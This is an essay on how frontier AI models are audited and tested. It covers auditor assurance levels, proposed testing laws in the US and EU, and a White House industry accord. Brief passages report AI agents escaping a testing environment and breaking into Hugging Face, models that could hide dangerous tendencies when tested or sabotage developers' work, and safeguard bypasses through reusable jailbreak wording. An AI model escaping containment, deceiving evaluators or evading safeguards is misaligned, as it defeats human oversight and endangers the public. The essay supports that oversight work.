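The two highest levels need new research, mostly because auditors must be able to show that a company has left nothing out. An employee could carry out a model's weights on a USB stick, or disable an important safeguard with a tiny change to the software. Rewards for whistleblowers would help. Researchers are also working on "proof of training", a way to confirm that a company trained a model with the data and computing power it declared.

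Auditors also need to see the information that companies most want to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique, may eventually let a company prove, for instance, that a training run stayed below an agreed limit without revealing anything else about it. At present they take too much computing to be practical for the largest models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried another system, which keeps the model secret from the testers and the test questions secret from the company. They have tried it only on small models that were not in commercial use.

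Continuous monitoring creates a security risk, because an attacker might use the auditors' connection to break into the company. One proposed solution is a data diode, a device that lets information travel in only one direction. A data centre could use one to send out a few agreed measurements without letting outsiders send commands back. Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by the end of that year, but only if large investments began soon. These dates look optimistic, because nobody has yet made the techniques work on the largest models.

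### What a profession needs

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI in January 2026. Most worked at government institutes or small specialist nonprofits, such as Apollo Research, which focused on deception by models, and SecureBio, which focused on biological risks. METR had come closest to auditing as the paper defines it. It reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that the company's models might sabotage its work, and read the unredacted version so that it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

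AVERI is mainly a think tank that develops standards and tools. It plans a few trial audits, but Brundage does not intend it to become a large auditor. Turning these scattered groups into a profession will require building several institutions that other kinds of auditor already have.

**Standards.** Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 and produced a first standard, AEF-1. Under it, evaluators must disclose their conflicts of interest and any limits on their access or their freedom to publish, and their pay must not depend on what they find. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard" to follow.

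AEF-1 does not set a limit on acceptable risk. Most existing legal rules require a company to have a safety policy but don't specify how good it must be, and companies' own promises are often too vague to check. An auditing profession could therefore become very good at confirming that companies follow weak policies. But if standards are detailed, companies may learn to satisfy the checklist while ignoring risks it leaves out.

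**Training and accreditation.** People can learn some of the work through research programmes. MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)*, for example, invites applications from research fellows who already know the field. Such a fellowship can produce good researchers, but it does not certify that someone is competent to lead an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further certificates in subjects such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. They would also train academics to work on audits part time.

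Illinois has created a need for such a qualification. Its new law requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Before the bill was signed, Governing reported that the auditors would have to show technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Without an accepted qualification, it is unclear what would demonstrate that expertise. An accounting firm might have long experience of auditing but little knowledge of AI, while a research group might have the reverse. Brundage and colleagues suggest that such organisations work together, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole report.

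**Liability.** A company whose share price falls after a bad report might sue the auditor, even if the report was honest. Most auditors have far less money than the companies they examine, so they might sensibly refuse to audit the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues want a legal safe harbour to protect auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. Companies could offer some of this protection now by promising in their contracts with auditors not to retaliate.

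But an auditor who could never be sued would have less reason to be careful. The protection would therefore depend on the auditor's good conduct. Lawmakers would also have to ensure that victims of an AI accident could still hold the developer or the auditor responsible. Writing such a rule will be difficult while auditors lack an agreed standard of good practice.

Donations and payments from AI companies supported most of this work at the start of 2026. AVERI had raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. The Illinois law should bring in more regular business. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual outside audits of large AI developers. The requirement does not begin until January 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Brundage and colleagues would prefer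 auditors not to depend on the companies they examine, and suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay instead. They do not choose between these options because there is little evidence about which would work best.

**Discipline.** American accountants who audit public companies answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created it after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, and gave it the power to inspect auditors' work and punish misconduct. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several governments would appoint its board, and many members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, so that neither industry could easily control it.

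AVERI expects to do some of this work through what Brundage calls "soft pressure", but it cannot bar anyone from practising. An AI auditor who does careless work today risks damage to their reputation and perhaps the loss of some clients, though a company that wants an easy audit might welcome the carelessness. California law gives public bodies a role in checking companies' claims, but Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that the state still needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment.

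### Adoption without a legal duty

Miranda Bogen, who formerly worked on responsible AI at Meta, argues that outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that she called for audits with practical effects. A law could give audits those effects, but Brundage and colleagues think customers, investors and insurers could provide some of them sooner.

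A bank choosing between two models cannot easily tell which developer has been more careful. Both developers say their models are safe, and the careful one may charge more because it spent more on safety. A trustworthy audit would help the bank choose, and might protect it in court by showing that it had taken reasonable care. Manufacturers already pay for safety marks on this principle. The mark of Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing organisation, goes on 22 billion products a year.

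Insurers could add to the pressure by charging businesses less when they use audited models. Businesses would then have a reason to prefer those models, and developers would have a reason to commission audits. The AI Underwriting Company, which also helps fund AVERI, has proposed an insurance standard along these lines. Cyberattack insurance offers some encouragement, since that market struggled until standard security assessments gave insurers enough information to set prices.

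At the start of 2026, some insurers were offering special cover for AI while others were trying to exclude it from their ordinary policies. Exclusions often need government approval, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to grant it. A business that knows it has no cover for AI accidents has a reason to buy some, or to look for a safer model. Governments could also refuse to buy AI for hospitals or the armed forces unless an accredited auditor had examined the developer.

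These incentives are weakest where a model endangers people who have no contract with its developer. A hospital that buys a model to summarise patients' records will pay for evidence that the summaries are accurate and the records stay private, but it has much less reason to pay for evidence that the model could not help a stranger make a virus. Insurance does not fully solve this problem, because an insurer pays only up to the policy's limit. A pandemic could cause losses far greater than the insurer and the developer could pay together, so the premium would not reflect the full danger.

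Brundage and colleagues concede much of this. They think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing it. They also note that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., put little emphasis on selling products, so pressure from customers would hardly affect them. Government buyers could partly fill the gap by insisting on audits of the whole company, since governments have a duty to people other than their suppliers' customers. Some checks also serve both groups, since a company that improves its security to reassure the hospital may also make its weights harder to steal.

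But customers can usually get what they want from a narrower audit. On its own, the market would probably produce many AAL-1 reports on commercial products and few serious checks on claims like the one about the monitored internal model, which no customer uses. Brundage and colleagues therefore see a legal duty to undergo audits as a safeguard in case market pressure is too weak, though they warn that it could burden companies without making anyone safer. Brundage is more doubtful about requiring developers to get government approval before deployment, which he thinks will "rarely if ever be the right approach for AI".

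## The case for compulsory testing by law

Customers and insurers can reward AI companies for being careful, but they cannot stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Supporters of mandatory testing want the state to have that power. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff notes that the biggest AI companies have proposed letting independent monitors in, but argues that only legislation can require every company to do so.

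### How governments test aircraft and medicines

Governments require companies to test many products that can kill people before selling them. The maker of a new airliner must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, that the design meets published safety standards. The FAA can also act after it has approved a design. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX from March 2019 to November 2020 after two crashes.

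Medicines go through a similar process. A company that wants to try a new drug on people must first submit its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can forbid the trial. The company tests the drug on small groups, then on larger ones, and the FDA reviews the results before allowing sales. It can withdraw its approval if serious side effects appear later.

In both industries the company has to prove its case, because it knows most about the product and profits from selling it. A public agency makes the final decision. This protects people who never agreed to the risk, such as families living under a flight path.

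The disadvantage is delay. Amodei proposes regulating AI in this way, but in the same June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complains about how slowly regulators approve medicines. He says a drug typically spends seven or eight years in the process, partly because the rules are based on the assumption that most candidates will fail. A frontier model may be out of date within a year, so regulators applying the same principle to AI would have to work much faster.

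### Amodei's proposal of June 2026

Amodei had opposed rules this strict a few years earlier. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on and hard to control later. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew which tests would matter, so he expected a detailed law to miss the worst dangers. He had seen this problem in Anthropic's own safety policy. When a company fixes its requirements in advance, he writes, the ones that matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort. Amending a law also takes much longer than rewriting a company's policy.

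By June 2026 he thought the main dangers were clear enough to name. The company in the first section announced that its new model could not help anyone build a biological weapon. His proposal would work roughly as follows for that company.

1. The law applies if training used more than a set amount of compute. Anthropic's accompanying framework puts this at 10²⁵ operations and adds tests of the company's revenue or spending.
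2. A qualified third party tests the model for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The company cannot leave out the biological tests because it is confident of the answer.
3. The government considers the findings. If it judges the risk unacceptable, it can "block or deter" the model's deployment. Amodei also wants it to be able to reverse a release.
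4. The company must protect the model's weights from theft, hire people to attack its defences, and promptly report serious incidents in the four areas.

Officials could block a model only because of the four risks, not because they disliked the political slant of its answers or wanted to protect jobs. Amodei also asks for safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He does not specify them, but a law could require officials to publish their reasons and let the company appeal to a court. These limits matter because delaying one company's product by three months can let a rival take over the market.

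The hardest part of the proposal is deciding what counts as unacceptable. Suppose testers find that a model makes a trained biologist 20% faster at a dangerous task but does not help a novice. Amodei wants "high standards of safety", which leaves officials to decide whether this model meets them. Supporters can reply that the FDA also weighs benefits against harms case by case, though it has decades of precedents.

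Amodei accepts that AI systems may soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and would then need stricter controls than he proposes. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he had added embedded evaluators and legal limits on the speed of development to his list of what a law should contain.

### Public testers or licensed private ones

Amodei leaves open who should do the testing. One option is a government agency like the FAA. Its staff could use classified knowledge about weapons and would not depend on the developer for their income. But an agency would have trouble hiring enough specialists, as Brundage and colleagues warn, and it could make the same mistake about every model. It could also end up relying on the developer's own staff, as the FAA did with Boeing.

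The alternative is a "regulatory market". Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed it for AI in 2019. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk. Private organisations compete to develop ways of achieving it, and the government licenses those whose methods work. Every developer must hire one of these private regulators. The government inspects the regulators and takes away the licence of any that do poor work.

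Private testers could change their methods in weeks, while a government agency might need a year to rewrite a regulation. They could also pay higher salaries than the agency. But developers might choose the most lenient tester. European law already lets makers of medical devices choose among approved private inspectors. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse kept its certificate for years while hiding from its inspectors that it filled breast implants with industrial silicone.

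Governments would find it harder to identify lenient testers in AI than in most industries. If the aircraft one inspector approves crash more often than another's, accident statistics eventually show it. Catastrophes caused by AI should be rare, so a careless tester and a careful one could have identical records until the first disaster. Officials would have to judge the quality of the tests directly, which would require many of the specialists the private system was supposed to make unnecessary.

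### The laws already in force or enacted

Europe has come closest to mandatory testing. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that they do.

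California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws follow in January 2027. All three use "the same core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law | Who is covered | What the company must do | Who tests or audits | Before which step | Who can stop the model | Largest fine |
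|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Developers of models posing "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the weights, report incidents | The company; under the Code, usually outsiders too; the Commission may run its own tests | Sale in the EU, with further checks afterwards | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
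| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report incidents | The company | Release, for the report | Nobody under this law | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | The company | Release, for the report | Nobody under this law | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
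| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | Much the same, plus a yearly audit | An independent auditor, from 2028 | No particular step | Nobody under this law | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of the state laws fully mandates testing, because none lets officials block a model that fails. They require companies to describe their safety measures and penalize those that don't follow them. Even the Illinois auditors will only check whether a company follows its own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), a report by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. New York's law had a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry.

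The fines are also small. A first violation in Illinois costs at most $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue at which the main duties begin. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case, as Latham & Watkins note in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A company that expects a new model to earn billions would hardly delay it to avoid the fine, though it might fear the bad publicity.

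The Commission's powers are much stronger. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company that refuses access. It can then order the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. But the company normally runs the first tests itself, and it does not need official approval before selling the model. The Code also calls for independent evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

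California's proposed Assure Act would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, as Washenko (2026) reported in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. Legislators introduced the bill in December, and it is not yet law.

### The bills in Congress

No federal law requires such testing. Congress became more interested after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Within days, members of the House of Representatives proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models, a plan described in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader proposals that were competing for support by early December. All three would create a regulator in the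 Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Who tests | Before which step | Who can stop the model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, with duties that vary by size | Private verifiers licensed by the government | No general approval before release; audits and continuing assessments | The government, through the Commerce Department | First version in committee since July; revised version published |
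| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Independent verifiers | Release, which needs official approval | The government, through the Commerce Department | Announced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside the companies | Internal use and release | The Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |

FRONTIER is close to a regulatory market. Under the July version, a new under secretary of commerce would license the verifiers and oversee their work, according to the sponsors' summary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The official would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and the minimum requirements for companies' safety plans. Hashim and colleagues point out that the revised version has no binding federal safety standards. Developers might therefore struggle to predict what would lead the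 government to block a model.

MONITOR resembles the approval of medicines, since a company would need permission before each release. SAFE AI goes furthest, as it would require models to meet government standards and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders by doing something unintended. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also promised civil penalties for violations. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Anthropic's June warning about recursive self-improvement within two years is right, that delay would use up most of the available time.

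None of these three proposals is likely to pass soon in its present form. In September, LegiScan's page on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed the July version still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. SAFE AI is the only proposal with formal support from both parties, and it has one Republican sponsor.

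### Whether federal law should override the states

Congress can override state laws on a subject, which lawyers call preemption. Supporters of preemption want one set of rules for the whole country. Without it, a company might need separate audits of the same model to meet different requirements in California and Illinois. States also lack the federal government's secret intelligence about weapons and foreign attackers.

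The objection is that a weak federal law could remove the only protections that exist, because the states have acted and Congress has not. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their July bill, FRONTIER, had narrower preemption but would still have displaced the three state laws in the table. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticised this and pointed out that the bill created a confidential channel for reporting incidents but dropped the June draft's protections for employees who used one, so an engineer who reported a danger could then lose their job.

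In September, Senate negotiators were still considering a draft that would override state laws and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two days after that report, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute urged senators to set a national minimum and let states add to it. The three December proposals all leave stronger state laws in place, which is a large change in six months. However, Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the June draft could still return in the next Congress and conflict with California's newest proposals.

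### What the government institutes can demand

Britain and the United States already have public bodies that test frontier models, but neither can force a developer to provide one. Ministers created the UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in 2023 without an act of Parliament. It tests models that companies agree to share. It can advise ministers and publish its findings but has no legal power to delay a release.

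Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and also relies on agreements with developers. In June a House committee approved a bill to give CAISI a basis in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A legal basis would make the centre harder for a later administration to close, but CAISI could not compel access unless Congress also gave it that power. SAFE AI would go further by making CAISI a regulator that could set binding requirements for companies.

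An executive order of June 2026 kept federal testing voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing before release, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. That month, however, after researchers bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed licences to export them. A company waiting for a licence has a strong reason to cooperate with the department's testers, although export law was not designed for safety testing. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

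Even people who fear giving the government too much power have a reason to support a law. Officials can already put pressure on AI companies without publishing a safety standard or treating every company alike. A statute of the kind Amodei proposes would give officials a clearer power to stop a model, but it would also restrict the reasons for which they could use that power.

### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

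Aircraft engineers know a great deal about how aircraft fail. Under American guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a new design for a billion hours to check, so engineers measure how often each part fails and combine the results. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in ten billion. A design that crashes only when both fail would meet the standard.

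Multiplying failure rates works only if the failures are independent. On the 737 MAX, flight-control software relied on a single sensor, and a false reading could make it push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The method is much less reliable for AI, because attackers do not choose their requests at random. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and a separate filter catches 99% of the dangerous answers. If these failures were independent, only one attempt in 10,000 would succeed. But someone who finds wording that defeats both safeguards can use it again and share it with thousands of others.

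Aircraft designs are also fairly stable. The same design may fly for decades, and the manufacturer must get approval for significant changes. AI companies change their models and safeguards every few weeks, so official approval would go out of date as quickly as an audit does. Testing every update would solve that problem but could delay urgent fixes to safeguards.

A model can be easier to withdraw than an aircraft or much harder, depending on how it was released. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within minutes. If it has published the weights, people around the world may have copies that no regulator can recall. A national law also has little hold over a foreign developer that publishes weights. The case for testing before release is therefore strongest for models with downloadable weights, because officials cannot undo the release.

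Medicine is a better comparison in one respect. Doctors used aspirin for about 70 years before scientists discovered how it relieves pain, so regulators can sensibly rely on trials to approve a product that nobody fully understands. But a model, unlike a drug, may recognise a test and hide a dangerous tendency. Researchers can also begin a drug trial with a few volunteers and stop if one falls ill, but nobody has an equally safe way to find out whether a powerful model would escape control.

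Defenders of the analogy with aircraft certification can point out that the United States began certifying aircraft in the 1920s, when designs were changing fast and engineers understood much less about why aircraft crashed. Standards improved as inspectors investigated accidents. This history is a good reason to start testing AI before the tests are perfect, but a weaker reason to trust the results, because early inspectors could learn from crashes that killed a few people at a time, and an AI failure could be much worse.

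### Models that never go on sale

A test before release cannot prevent harm that happens earlier. In the July incident, the agents escaped from OpenAI's testing environment. Representative Erin Houchin, one of FRONTIER's sponsors, cited the escape as a reason for the bill in a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But a law that applied only when OpenAI wanted to sell the model would not have prevented the escape. A company might also use a powerful model to automate its research and never sell it.

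Existing laws do little about the risks of developers using their own models internally. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send state officials summaries of any catastrophic risks they find from this use, but it does not let officials forbid it. The European rules apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so a model used only inside an American laboratory could largely avoid them.

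Aviation and medicine have stricter rules. A manufacturer needs the FAA's permission to fly a prototype, and a drug company cannot start a human trial if the FDA objects. The analogy with these industries therefore supports controls on AI before internal deployment as well as before sale. ARI and its allies asked senators for checks at both points, and SAFE AI would require them.

A rule requiring tests before internal use would be harder to enforce than one requiring tests before sale. Product releases are public, but outsiders may not know when 20 researchers start using a new version of a model. Developers also try out unfinished versions throughout training. Requiring official approval for every version would slow research drastically, but if only the final version needed approval, employees might already have used an earlier one with nearly the same abilities. Evaluators inside the company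 could help by watching for important changes, though lawmakers would still have to define which changes count.

Even a test before internal deployment could come too late, because the July agents escaped during testing. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules to FRONTIER. Such rules could require developers to isolate models from outside systems before testing them. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses similarly need secure buildings before they begin an experiment.

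### Whether the rules would protect large companies

Opponents of compulsory testing warn that it could protect the companies it is meant to control. A large developer can spread the cost of lawyers, security staff and tests over billions of dollars of revenue, while a new competitor may have to pay much of the same cost before it has any customers. Delay also hurts a small company more, because it may run out of money while it waits for approval.

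The usual reply is to exempt small companies. Most duties in the state laws begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic's framework sets a similar threshold. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of FRONTIER, said the bill would focus only on "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Rules like these would impose few duties on a start-up that adapts an existing model for dentists.

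But an exemption based on money could leave dangerous models untested. A small company can build one, especially as training becomes cheaper, and a virus designed with its help would be no less deadly than one designed with a large company's model. Lawmakers could instead set the limit by what a model can do, but they would then need some way to test small companies' models before knowing whether the law applied to them. Free public testing would reduce the burden on those companies, at the taxpayer's expense.

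Large companies could also benefit by helping to write weak rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety. Amodei's public proposals in November were stronger than the draft bill.

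A company's support for regulation is poor evidence that the regulation is good. Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the industry's campaign against the Illinois law, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. They may have thought audits would reduce the danger, or that they could afford them more easily than their rivals. Lawmakers can guard against the second possibility by making the duties grow with a company's size and by not letting companies choose the standard they are tested against.

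## The case for voluntary agreements

The Trump administration would rather have AI companies control these risks themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that in September Vice President JD Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, describe a libertarian version of this view, in which government only enforces existing laws and helps industry regulate itself through "soft law", such as voluntary standards.

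David Sacks is the best-known advocate of this approach. He is a venture capitalist who served as the White House's "AI czar" and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology.

### The argument against compulsion

Companies can act on a voluntary agreement much faster than on a law. The audits that Illinois requires do not begin until January 2028, but the companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 have agreed to hire auditors by the end of December.

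A voluntary agreement is also easier to correct than a law. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, bases its argument on the "option value" of information, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose lawmakers must choose between two testing rules, and a year's experience would show which one works. If they choose now, they may impose the wrong rule and take years to repeal it. The center wants any future AI rules to be reviewed regularly and to expire after a set period. But waiting is only better if little goes wrong in the meantime, and supporters of a pause deny that society can count on this. A voluntary agreement could at least provide some protection during the wait.

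The companies also know their own models best, and they may speak more freely to testers who cannot block a release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examine models before release since 2024. It favours a proposal for companies to share any model with significant new abilities a few weeks before release, so that officials can prepare for the threats it creates. This would need no new law. The institute warns that a legal power to block models will "inevitably become a tool of political power". "Inevitably" is too strong, but the Commerce Department's use of export licences against Anthropic shows that the worry is reasonable.

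Administration officials also suspect the motives of companies that ask for regulation. In a February 2025 speech in Paris, quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vance said that too many rules might "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and suggested that some companies wanted them in order to crush future competitors. Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was harming start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder, called the attack "perplexing".

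Sacks also fears losing to China. In June he put the American lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). A three-month approval process would use up a third to a half of that. In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one public comparison of models. Sacks responded that "Permissionless innovation is how America won the internet" (Axios, 2026, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*). This is a good argument against slow tests, but a much weaker one against tests that take a week.

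Sacks thinks product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline AI companies, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Under this approach, people harmed by an unsafe product can sue its maker, so regulators do not have to predict every danger. Sacks also said in an interview, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), that making products safe is a company's basic duty and that companies should slow down on their own if they need to.

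Lawsuits work best when the victims survive and the company can afford to pay them, and a catastrophe might leave neither true. Sacks worries about this less than Amodei does because he thinks the fears are exaggerated. "I think this is becoming a panic", he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

### What six companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came together in about a week. The idea came from a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg sent round a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, helped gather support, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Trump and the companies signed it on 29 September.

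Trump and six company leaders signed the accord: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Zuckerberg and Huang. Some reports list SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Others make the group seem larger because some executives attended the White House lunch but their companies did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon.

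Each company promised four layers of control, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail. The company mentioned earlier says it uses its strongest internal model only under monitoring.

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors the model's abilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It also has to ensure that the model does not break into other systems. The monitoring software belongs to this layer.
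2. **An internal team.** Other employees check that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems. They might discover that an engineer had switched it off.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Independent assessors examine whether the controls and monitoring work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from all these groups and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

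This structure is sensible because each layer may reveal failures in the one before it. But the accord sets no level of risk at which a company must hold back a model. It also does not specify how deep the outside audit must go, so an AAL-1 review lasting a few weeks might be enough. None of the four layers requires publishing the auditor's findings.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The companies have given their word, but no court or regulator can punish them merely for breaking it. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

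Supporters of the accord disagree about what it is for. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu says he treats the job as done. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". Its text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

### The deadlines, and what has no deadline

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

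| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How much power the team has |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the audit must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be fully working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards must be |
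| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping its promises | What happens if the committee finds a breach |

The wording is weakest for the board review. The White House said only that the companies "will aim" to hold it by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

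The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have the internal standards that the auditors would presumably check. This might work well if the auditors help make the standards stricter, but it would work badly if a company hired someone to approve whatever it wrote. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) describes the only enforcement as "the calendar itself".

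The task force has until mid-February to advise on how government should handle AI, 120 days after it adopted its charter on 15 October. It has asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to report on risks from cyberattack, biology and loss of control over models, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Sacks co-chairs that council, so a leading opponent of compulsory approval will help to assess the risks that might justify it.

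### A standards body modelled on finance

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a more permanent institution, a US-led standards body that would test frontier models. Hassabis wrote that testing had to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". By September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The talks had begun before Amodei called for a slowdown that month.

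The proposal is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA writes detailed rules, sets the exams that brokers must pass, inspects firms, and can fine or expel those that misbehave. It can draw on the industry's knowledge, and brokerage firms fund it through fees, so taxpayers do not have to.

But federal law requires nearly all firms that trade securities for the public to join FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels can lose its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a public regulator, must approve most of FINRA's rules. It also inspects FINRA and hears appeals against its punishments. If an AI body copied FINRA's staffing and procedures but lacked this legal support, a developer that failed the body's tests could resign and release the model anyway.

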